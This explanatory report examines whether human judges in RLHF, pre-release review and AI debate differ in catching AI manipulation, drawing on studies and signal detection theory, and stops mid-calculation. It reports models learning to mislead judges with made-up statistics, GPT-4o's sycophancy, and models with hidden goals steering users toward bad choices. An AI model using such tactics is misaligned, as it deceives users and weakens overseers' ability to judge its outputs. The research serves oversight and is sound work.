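# Whether human judges differ in their ability to detect AI manipulation, and how such differences could be measured and used

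## Why AI developers rely on human judges

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to continue text from a very large amount of writing. This training isn't enough to make it a useful assistant, so developers then adjust it, partly based on which of its answers people prefer. People also test new models before release. Some researchers want people to one day referee arguments between AI systems about questions that no person could answer unaided. In this report, a *judge* is a person in any of these roles, also called a rater, labeler, annotator or evaluator in papers.

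A model can get a favourable verdict by giving a good answer or by manipulating the judge, which means exploiting weaknesses in the judge's reasoning or emotions instead of giving good reasons. Some people may be reliably better than others at noticing manipulation. If so, a developer could hire them, train others to match them or give their verdicts more weight, and would end up with a different model. Whether this is realistic depends first on how verdicts influence a model.

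### From a verdict to a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and use these to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the reward model because people are too slow and expensive to score every answer, but it tends to inherit the judges' blind spots.

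A simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to comparisons. If two answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the estimated probability that a judge prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that judges really made as probable as possible.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. One reading-comprehension question asked whether redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read, would (A) promote an overall improvement in the publications or (B) bring publishers more money. After RLHF, a model defended B, the wrong answer, with made-up quotations full of statistics, including a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. A judge agreed, commenting that the "statement and statistics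 indicate that the answer is correct".

Judges in that study rated one answer at a time. Suppose instead that a judge compares this defence of B with a plain, correct defence of A. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are those of ordinary RLHF.

1. The judge has three minutes, finds the statistics impressive and picks B. The dataset now holds one more line, "B preferred to A", with no record of the reason and none of which answer is true.
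2. The reward model so far scores A higher by 0.5, so it puts the probability of this choice at only 38%. Training corrects the apparent mistake by raising B's score and lowering A's.
3. Other judges compare similar pairs. If 70% of them choose the answer with the fake statistics, the scores settle where the formula gives 70%, which is a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, for the wrong answer.
4. The language model tries out answers to new questions. Those with confident figures in them now score better than plain ones, true or not, and training makes them more common.

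No one in this process intended to build a misleading model. The choice of judges matters at the third step. If developers replace half of the judges with people who fall for the statistics only 10% of the time, the share choosing B drops to 40%, and the formula gives the correct answer a lead of about 0.41. The pipeline then rewards the correct answer, with no other changes.

To find out how often this happens in practice, Wen and colleagues measured correctness and human approval separately, before and after RLHF. In their three set-ups, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In one of them, judges accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it.

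These figures should be discounted heavily. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage. Under those conditions, a model has little to learn except how to sound right. The critics re-ran one set-up with the passages restored and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading pattern disappeared. The pattern was also absent when they used the newer model with the short passages, though accuracy then stayed near chance. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study therefore illustrates the mechanism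 well but provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a competently run pipeline.

RLHF is a smaller part of training than it once was. Lambert describes it as one component of what developers now call post-training, alongside methods that reward a model when a program verifies its answer. AI systems also now produce much of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and a smaller contract with a data vendor might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. Human judgments matter most for tasks where no automatic check exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research has many such tasks, and that human approval does not indicate correctness on them.

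### Verdicts before release

Judges have a second chance to catch problems when a finished model is reviewed for release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this review did not stop a flawed model from being released. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

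OpenAI's review of the update before launch included automated tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with in-house experts and a trial with a small number of users. Some of the experts reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' judgment and launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

Two groups of judges disagreed, and the smaller group, the experts, was closer to the truth. The episode supports only limited conclusions, because the experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and a company looking back on a failure will naturally remember the people who had misgivings. Chandna and colleagues also point out that optimising for users' clicks differs from optimising for hired annotators' verdicts. Still, the developer had two sets of verdicts and no agreed way to decide which deserved more weight.

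### Debate and consultancy

When a judge simply compares two answers, nothing helps them notice a flaw in a persuasive one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses *debate*, a procedure meant to provide that help. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge reads the transcript and picks the winner. The debaters are trained only to win, by playing this game repeatedly, much as programs learn to play Go. The hope is that honesty will be the best strategy, because each debater's opponent has an incentive to expose any lie.

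"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can follow both. Debate is appealing because people can check arguments that they could not have come up with.

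The usual baseline for debate is *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy on the same questions, the improvement comes from hearing the opposing side. Consultancy is also closer to everyday use of a chatbot, where a single fluent system argues unopposed.

Irving and Askell think debate amplifies differences between judges. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out should become less biased through debate. If a judge instead accepts whatever supports the bias, both debaters have a reason to appeal to it, and the one that wins most often may be the most malicious. This reasoning leads to their threshold conjecture, that debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails for those below it. If they are right, even a modest difference in ability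 between two people could matter a great deal when the threshold lies between them.

The researchers who proposed the threshold model described it as "only intuition". The zone between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could differ from question to question, so that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The researchers also could not say whether most people are above or below the threshold.

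Irving and Askell ran a few informal trials, which did not settle much and which they decline to treat as data. In one game, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could check a single pixel from each side. The honest player usually won, but a judge could spoil the game by demanding a rapid list of details, which a human liar struggles to invent but an AI system might not. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who sat through the whole exchange misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. The layperson's mistake seems to have come from the format at least as much as from the person, which is a warning for anyone who wants to rank judges.

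*Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the possibility that debate will fail even with excellent judges, because it has no good way to add up correlated evidence. Correlated findings may share the same hidden flaw and so prove less than they appear to.

### Four questions about judges

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". Their model was the superforecasters, amateurs who for years beat many professionals at predicting world events. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, whereas debate is meant for questions with no known answers.

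Four of the seven questions they put to social scientists concern the individual judge. The first is how well people judge by default, that is, whether debate would produce honest answers if the judge were an untrained person picked at random. The debaters are not random, because they will have learned either to help or to exploit this judge.

Relying on human judges raises the question of whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones. A filter for selecting good judges might compare each judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. Ideally the filter would work without known correct answers, but an experimenter needs them to test it, along with false answers plausible enough to tempt the judge. Selecting judges by subject expertise may be a poor substitute for such a filter, since someone can know a field without being good at judging arguments about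 it.

The remaining two questions are whether the ability transfers from one domain to another and whether people can learn it. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer, but suggest that skill at evaluating arguments might transfer better. If it does not, judges' success on test questions will be weak evidence of how well they can evaluate a highly capable debater's new arguments. For training, Irving and Askell list practice, peer review, tournaments and argument mapping (diagramming an argument's structure), and they leave open which works best.

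### The UK AI Security Institute's version

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a list of problems on "systematic human error" inspired by Irving and Askell. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but systematic errors lean the same way, and a model can learn from them, as with the fake statistics above. AISI assumes that the model knows more about the task than the judges do, and that each output has a true quality which someone could in principle establish. The problem is then to design a procedure that gets good training signals from imperfect judges.

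AISI asks whether developers should give less weight to a verdict when the judge is unsure of it, or to all of a person's verdicts when their confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right. The second option is close to selecting judges, but it selects for calibration rather than skill. Someone who claims to be 55% sure and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their verdicts are almost useless.

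Most of the other problems are about helping or combining judges by pooling their verdicts, letting them talk to each other first, giving them more time, letting them question the model, or pairing them with weaker AI assistants, whose advice people may ignore or follow uncritically. Another problem concerns debate between two copies of the same strong model. A further one is whether laypeople can judge an AI expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone or crispness, as they sometimes can with human experts. Training a model on such judgments looks risky, because a model under pressure to win approval could learn to produce the same features.

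AISI gives much less attention to two of the four questions. It lists no problem about whether a judge's ability carries over to new domains, and it touches on training only by asking whether people can learn how much time to spend on a decision. Its list focuses more on improving procedures than on improving the judges themselves. *AI alignment is a human problem*, which Irving later co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others, makes a broader case for this kind of research. It argues that human judgements enter every stage of alignment training, but that their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined".

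### What the case for better judges has to assume

Selecting, training or weighting judges for their ability to catch manipulation relies on five premises, and a later one can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

1. **People differ.** Some judges catch manipulation more often than others, by more than luck would produce. Wen and colleagues found that error rates rose after RLHF for 71% to 90% of their judges, depending on the set-up, and so did not rise for everyone. Chance could explain the exceptions, and Wen and colleagues say themselves that they did not study judges of varying ability.
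2. **The difference can be measured.** This takes test items whose correct verdict the experimenter knows, and a score that does not reward mere suspicion. A judge who rejects everything catches every manipulation.
3. **It carries over to new cases.** Test items have known answers. The cases for which developers most need judges do not.
4. **It survives a model trained against it.** Once the better judges' verdicts become the training signal, the model gets its rewards for whatever still slips past them, and may learn to exploit the errors that they have in common.
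5. **Using it beats the alternatives.** Developers could spend the same money on automatic checks, AI assistants, larger panels or more time per verdict. Scale counts against being choosy. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced system might take up to tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. Ten million verdicts shared among 10,000 people come to 1,000 each; if only one person in a hundred qualifies, the remaining 100 face 100,000 each.

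## What it means to catch manipulation

Before anyone can test whether judges catch manipulation, they have to decide which outputs are manipulative. Philosophers and AI developers have proposed several definitions, which differ mainly on whether manipulation must be hidden and whether it must be deliberate.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. Many cases do involve secrecy, such as an advert disguised as a friend's advice. But requiring secrecy is awkward for research on detection because, read strictly, it implies that nobody could recognise manipulation and still fall for it. People often recognise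 a guilt trip and give in anyway.

Susser and colleagues also think manipulation harms people's autonomy, roughly their capacity to decide for themselves. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that someone can fall for manipulation while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If they are right, an experimenter can label an output manipulative because of how it works, without first showing that it harmed anyone's autonomy.

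Google DeepMind's working definition of manipulation, from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), is persuasion that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. It can do so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead offers relevant facts and sound reasons openly, and succeeds only if they withstand the person's scrutiny. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Because the definition is based on method, a failed attempt still counts as manipulation, and so does one that talks someone into a choice that happens to suit them. The EU's AI Act is narrower and bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

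The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to language models. In the earlier example of the fake statistics, nobody planned to mislead anyone. For AI outputs, it is more useful to drop the requirements of secrecy and intent and ask only whether the influence works by exploiting weaknesses instead of giving good reasons.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model recommends a sleep supplement and cites four real trials, all favourable, but leaves out two that found side effects. A reader who assumes the list is complete will draw a conclusion that the full evidence doesn't support, so the answer is manipulative even though every statement in it is true. In a debate, citing the same four trials would be ordinary advocacy, because the judge knows that each side picks its best evidence and expects the opponent to mention the side effects. The same text can therefore be manipulative in one setting and fair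 in another. Akbulut and colleagues even gave their comparison group one-sided information cards as the baseline.

Flattery can also be accurate. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists flattery as a manipulation tactic, with the example "It seems from your response that you are really knowledgeable about this." This would be a correct answer to an expert who asked how much they know. If it comes right before a doubtful recommendation, it gives the expert no reason to accept the recommendation but may make them less inclined to question it. One test is to delete the compliment and see whether the recommendation convinces fewer people. If it does, the compliment was persuading people when only reasons should.

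The third case is a false answer with no strategy behind it. A model that gets a unit conversion wrong and states the result plainly has made an honest error, and a judge who corrects it has shown knowledge of units, not skill at catching manipulation. RLHF makes honest errors harder to distinguish from manipulation, because training also rewards any error that judges tend to miss. Errors reinforced this way should cluster where judges are least able to check, whereas there is no reason to expect this of ordinary mistakes.

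### Recognising, resisting and answering correctly

"Detecting manipulation" can mean three things. A judge can recognise that an output uses a manipulative tactic. They can resist the tactic and reach the same verdict they would have reached without it. Or they can reach the right answer, regardless of how.

A detective story shows how these can differ. It is one of four that Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used in an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Fiona Duncan took a diamond necklace at a party, and her pointed heels left marks in the carpet. Suspicion also falls on Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. One AI system might accuse Fiona in plain language, while another accuses the colonel in impressive legal jargon.

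- Ruth notices the jargon and finds it irritating, but it still leaves her feeling that the case against the colonel is the more professional one. She accuses him. She has recognised the tactic without resisting it.
- Omar pays no attention to style. He thinks about the carpet and accuses Fiona. He has resisted the tactic and found the right answer without recognising anything.
- Jane spots the jargon and ignores it, but she thinks the pockets are decisive and would have accused the colonel anyway. She has recognised and resisted the tactic and is still wrong.
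- Now move the jargon to the side accusing Fiona. Peter, whom jargon impresses, accuses Fiona. He is right, though he has neither recognised nor resisted the tactic.

Resistance is the hardest of the three to observe, because it compares a judge's verdict with the one the same judge would have given without the tactic, and researchers can see only one of the two. They can show the manipulated version to some people and a different version to others, but this measures the tactic's average effect rather than any one person's resistance. A judge with a strong prior belief may also look resistant only because nothing would have changed their mind. Resisting a tactic also differs from voting against it, since someone who always rejects the more polished side is still basing the verdict on polish.

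### The detective-story experiment

Liu and colleagues built 68 debates from their four stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones.

Every story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones. To make a manipulated debate, the researchers had a language model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four tactics, and left the rest unchanged:

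- Anchoring ties later arguments back to the facts that the side presented first, so that the first impression dominates.
- Verbosity adds words and supporting detail, so that the case seems more complete.
- Jargon adds technical or legal language that contributes no substance.
- Fallacies are errors of reasoning such as a false dilemma or a straw man.

The culprit's accuser used the tactic in half of the manipulated debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. This is a good way around the problem of defining manipulation. A good reason should help the true side more than the false one, so a tactic that helps whichever side uses it must be working in some other way.

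The researchers recruited people online and analysed the verdicts of 369 of them. Each person judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the real culprit. Among the judges, 66.9% chose the side that spoke first when it used a tactic, compared with 49.7% when its opponent used one. The main result is half of this gap, an average shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used the tactic, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2.

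Estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, which is unsurprising with about 75 judges per tactic. The data provide no evidence that one tactic works better than another.

The pooled result is reasonably good evidence that rhetoric can move judges even when an opponent can reply. The size of the shift is less certain. Liu and colleagues first tried each manipulated debate on six AI models, and kept it only if it moved at least one of them toward the manipulated side and none away. The 8.6-point shift therefore comes from debates that had already worked on at least one model, and jargon or long-windedness in general may have less effect. The verbose versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to substance. The confidence interval accounts for chance in who took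 part, but not for the use of only four stories.

In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a tactic. Only 72 people judged a plain debate, so this result may be due to chance. Still, the raw figures show a benefit from the tactics only for the second speaker.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed the effect entirely. Judges named the culprit about half the time in both plain and manipulated debates, the rate expected from chance. The tactics moved judges toward the correct answer as often as away from it, so the changes in accuracy cancelled out.

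Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. They interpret this as a bias toward the first speaker. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could come from differences between the stories instead.

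### Whether noticing helped

After the verdict, the researchers defined bias as features of style or reasoning that might sway a judge, and asked people whether they had noticed any. In manipulated debates, 55.2% said they had, compared with 48.6% in plain debates, which contained no planted tactic. There were so few plain debates that chance could easily produce a gap this small. Most of the reported noticing may therefore reflect people's readiness to suspect bias (their criterion) rather than their ability to tell the two kinds of debate apart (their sensitivity).

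People did worse on more specific questions. Of the 297 judges of manipulated debates, 88 named the side that was using a tactic and 33 named the tactic. Almost half of those 33 had read a verbose debate. The wording of the question may partly explain the low numbers, because it described anchoring as organising later arguments around facts already stated, which sounds like good debating.

| What the judge identified | Number of judges | Chose the manipulated side | Named the real culprit |
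|---|---|---|---|
| That some bias was present | 164 | 63% (others: 53%) | 54% (others: 48%) |
| Which side was using it | 88 | 48% (others: 63%) | 52% (others: 51%) |
| Which tactic it was | 33 | 45% (others: 60%) | 39% (others: 53%) |

Only one of these six comparisons is statistically significant. Judges who could name the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who could not. Recognising the manipulation appears to have protected them, and Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a tactic may lead people to discount the argument.

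The order of the questions allows another explanation, because people said which side was biased only after they had voted. Someone who has just accused Fiona has a motive to see the side accusing the colonel as biased, and vice versa. Judges who had voted against the manipulated side would therefore name it as biased more often, even if none of them had noticed anything before deciding. Asking about bias before the vote would not solve this, because it would put judges on their guard. A better test would measure the same people's recognition on one set of debates and their resistance on another.

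Judges who identified which side was using manipulation were no more accurate than the other judges. One possible explanation is that in half of the debates the manipulative side was right about who was guilty, so judges who rejected its argument would have chosen the innocent suspect.

Familiarity with the specific tactic used in a debate did not help either, since people who reported it chose the manipulated side just as often as those who did not (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). Self-reported experience of judging debates was not associated with higher accuracy, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. These measures are all self-reported, so they are weak evidence of how measured skill would affect accuracy.

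The evidence that judges relied on may have mattered more. Among those who explained their verdict in the necklace story, 29 of the 34 who cited physical evidence accused the right person, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. Yet across all four stories, judges who relied on physical evidence chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, about as often as other judges. They were more like Peter than Omar, often right but not resistant. The numbers are small, and in two of the stories hardly anyone mentioned physical evidence.

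Each person judged only one debate, so the experiment cannot show whether the 88 who named the right side were better judges or just had easier debates.

### Susceptibility without a question about noticing

Sabour and colleagues measured how much an AI system could sway people with no opponent present. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical decisions. Some were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others were about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

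A neutral version of the model tried to serve the user. A second had a hidden goal of steering the user toward a particular bad option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The researchers counted a harmful shift when a participant's top choice moved from the best option to a bad one, or from one bad option to another.

For purchases, harmful shifts occurred in 61% of decisions with the hidden goal, 60% with the goal and the list of tactics, and 28% with the neutral version. For emotional problems, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%. People change their minds in any conversation, so the neutral version serves as a baseline. Compared with it, the hidden goal alone added about 33 points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. The paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral version on purchases, which would make that effect somewhat smaller.

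These shifts are much larger than those in the detective-story debates. The absence of an opponent may be part of the reason, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence for this.

This measures susceptibility, the opposite of resistance, and does not show how many people recognised what was happening. The researchers never asked participants about that and only counted those who raised the idea of an ulterior motive unprompted, in comments at the end. For purchases, 13% did so after talking to the version with only a hidden goal, and 29% after talking to the version that also had the list of tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. More people probably had suspicions but didn't mention them.

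The purchase figures suggest that people may recognize manipulation more often without resisting it better. The list of tactics roughly doubled the share of people who mentioned an ulterior motive, but harmful shifts remained about as common. With 38 people in each of these groups, the difference in comments could be due to chance.

### Which ability a developer needs

For training data, resistance matters most, because the reward model learns only from a judge's verdict. Ruth is privately irritated by the jargon, but her verdict still teaches the model to reward it. Jane is more useful, even though she also accuses the wrong person, because her mistake has nothing to do with jargon and will mostly average out if other judges make different mistakes.

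Developers want right answers too, but accuracy on a test can be misleading. If the better-argued answers in the test also tend to be the true ones, Peter will get an excellent score. But he would still reward a model that argues well for something false.

Reviewers who test a model before release need to recognize manipulative tactics even when they support good answers, because the developer wants to know whether the model uses such tactics at all. OpenAI's experts perhaps had part of this ability, since they sensed a problem with the new GPT-4o but could not name it.

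Recognizing a manipulative tactic is not enough to show how dangerous it is. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In conversations about public policy, a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, did so in 30.3% of its responses. A model given a covert goal but no such instructions used them in 8.8%. These percentages depend on the accuracy of the AI system that counted the tactics, which the researchers had checked against human annotations. Both models changed more minds than information cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two models. A developer who only counted tactics would have judged the first model far more dangerous than the second. Measuring how much a model influences people takes a separate experiment, which should use typical users because unusually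 resistant judges would make the model look safer than it is.

Someone investigating an incident starts from a bad outcome and has the transcript and plenty of time. They first need the right answer, to establish that the model's advice was wrong. Then they need the most specific form of recognition, which is naming the tactic, because only that separates manipulation from an honest error and gives the developer something to fix. Just 11% of Liu and colleagues' judges managed this, though they were untrained and had read a single short debate. Resistance matters less, because the investigator already knows that something went wrong. Hindsight is a greater danger, because it can make an ordinary mistake look like a tactic.

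## Separating a judge's ability from suspicion and luck

Whichever of these abilities a developer wants, a judge's test score also depends on luck and on how readily the judge suspects manipulation. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates ability from suspicion. Separating ability from luck mostly requires more test items, often hundreds per judge.

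### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Suppose a test contains 100 manipulative outputs and 100 honest ones, and judges flag those they think are manipulative. Nadia flags 80 of the manipulative outputs and 40 of the honest ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 40%. Tom flags fewer outputs of both kinds, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Nadia catches more manipulation, but she makes twice as many false accusations.

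Signal detection theory assumes that every output produces some suspicion in the judge. The amount varies because some honest outputs look fishy and some manipulative ones look innocent. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal distribution for each kind of output. The distribution for honest outputs has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which sets the scale. The distribution for manipulative outputs has the same standard deviation but a higher average, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The judge flags an output whenever suspicion exceeds some threshold *k*.

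Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are enough to calculate d′. The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.6) ≈ 0.25 and z(0.8) ≈ 0.84. Because the curve is symmetrical, z(1 − p) = −z(p).

1. A share F of honest outputs lies above the threshold, so a share 1 − F lies below it. Therefore k = z(1 − F) = −z(F).
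2. A share 1 − H of manipulative outputs lies below the threshold. Their curve has its centre at d′ instead of 0, so k − d′ = z(1 − H) = −z(H).
3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A neutral judge would put the threshold halfway between the two averages, at d′/2. The criterion c is the distance from that point to the judge's actual threshold:

$$c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

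A negative c means that the judge accuses readily, and a positive c means that the judge needs a lot of evidence first.

| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | −0.842 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 |

Nadia and Tom are equally good at telling manipulative outputs from honest ones, but Nadia is more suspicious. For comparison, judges in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues reported bias almost as often in plain debates as in manipulated ones, so their d′ as a group was only about 0.17.

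Nadia and Tom also have the same accuracy, 70%, but only because their criteria are equally far from neutral. A judge with the same d′ and a criterion of −1 would flag 94% of the manipulative outputs and 67% of the honest ones, and would be right 63% of the time. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that both percentage correct and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate mix sensitivity with bias.

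The distinction matters because a developer may be able to change a judge's criterion just by changing the instructions. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. The distinction also helps explain why some people score higher. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of people and AI systems trying to tell human answers from AI ones, people who used chatbots more often had higher sensitivity in one of the two tasks. Hit rates alone could not have shown this, because frequent users might just be quicker to suspect AI.

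### What a test can hide

A test made up only of manipulative outputs can't measure d′. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The researchers varied only how the recommendation was presented, including how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. When these claims were more detailed, the hit rate stayed at 99% or above, but the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Human judges may react differently to such claims, but if their false alarms did rise, a test without honest items would miss it.

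Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the criterion. In 98% of catches, the models' stated reasons named the requirement that the recommendation had violated, so the models were not just rejecting at random. Some loss of sensitivity is still hard to rule out, because hit rates of 99% and 99.99% look identical on a few dozen items but differ by about 1.4 on the z scale. Test items should therefore be hard enough that even good judges miss some.

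When a judge catches every manipulative item, d′ has no finite value, because z(1) is infinite. One common correction adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the judge's counts, and one item to each total, so ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. This makes d′ finite, but on a short test its value then depends heavily on the correction.

The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much for manipulative outputs as for honest ones. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption "particularly suspect" in general. It looks doubtful here because manipulation ranges from crude flattery to careful omission. If it is false, d′ changes with the criterion, and the comparison between Nadia and Tom is only approximate.

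Flags alone can't test this assumption, but ratings can. Suppose judges rate their suspicion from 1 to 6. Treating only a 6 as a flag gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, treating a 5 or 6 as a flag gives another, and so on. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates produces a curve, and the area under it is the probability that the judge would rate a random manipulative output above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Ratings also let developers choose the cut-off afterwards instead of accepting each judge's own.

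### When manipulation is rare

Half of the outputs in Nadia and Tom's test were manipulative. The share in ordinary use is presumably much lower. Suppose it is 1%, so 10,000 outputs include 100 manipulative ones and 9,900 honest ones. Nadia catches 80 of the 100 but also flags 3,960 honest outputs, so only 80 of her 4,040 accusations are right, or about 2%. Tom catches 60 and flags 1,980 honest outputs, so about 3% of his accusations are right. Their d′ is the same as in the test, but a larger share of their accusations are wrong because honest outputs now far outnumber manipulative ones.

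Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here. Nadia is now right about 60% of the outputs and Tom about 80%, but someone who never flags anything is right about 99%.

A stricter criterion helps only up to a point. A judge with the same d′ who flagged 1% of honest outputs would catch about 11% of the manipulative ones, and about one in ten of their accusations would be right. To catch 80% of manipulative outputs and be right in half of their accusations, a judge would need a d′ of about 3.2, roughly three times Nadia's.

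Another option is to re-examine the flagged outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who were found to disagree about X-rays partly because they used different criteria. They were then told to read every image with a lenient criterion and re-examine the positives with a strict one. If Tom rechecked everything Nadia flagged, and his mistakes were independent of hers, he would also flag 48 manipulative outputs and 792 honest ones, so almost 6% of the remaining accusations would be right. The real figure would probably be lower, because outputs that look suspicious to one person tend to look suspicious to another.

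When only a small share of judges' accusations are correct, investigators can still use them to decide where to look, but a developer cannot treat a single accusation as proof.

### Choosing between two outputs

RLHF comparisons usually show the judge two answers at once. Suppose exactly one of the two is manipulative and the judge has to say which. The judge can simply pick whichever seems more suspicious, with no need for a threshold. The difference in suspicion between the two outputs has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two outputs add up. The probability of a correct choice is therefore

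$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a point on the bell curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 1.10, Nadia and Tom would both be right 78% of the time. Neither k nor c appears in the formula, so Nadia's greater suspicion no longer matters. If she adds the same amount of suspicion to both outputs, the difference between them stays the same.

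This is why comparisons suit RLHF better than flags when judges differ in how suspicious they are. When reviewers check outputs one at a time before a release, those differences still affect their verdicts.

However, comparisons do not remove every kind of bias. The formula assumes that the judge does not favor one position, such as the first speaker in a debate. Suspicion of a particular feature does not cancel out either. A judge who distrusts polished writing will pick the plainer answer even when it is the manipulative one. In real preference data, both answers may be honest or both manipulative, and judges are asked to choose the better answer, which tests their resistance to manipulation more than their ability to recognize it.

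### How much of a score is luck

Suppose 400 judges take a test of 20 such pairs, and all of them have exactly the same ability, a 57% chance of being right on each pair (a d′ of about 0.25). Their scores will still differ. The standard deviation of the scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 percentage points. The binomial distribution gives each judge a 2.9% chance of getting 16 or more pairs right, so about 11 of the 400 will do so. A developer would see 11 people with scores of 80% or more in a group that averages 57%, and might hire them. On 20 new pairs, they would average 57%.

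Now suppose the judges do differ, and their true accuracies (the scores they would get on an endless test) average 57% with a standard deviation of 5 points. About two-thirds of the judges then have a true accuracy between 52% and 62%. Reliability is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in scores that comes from these lasting differences.

1. The variance of the true accuracies is 0.05² = 0.0025.
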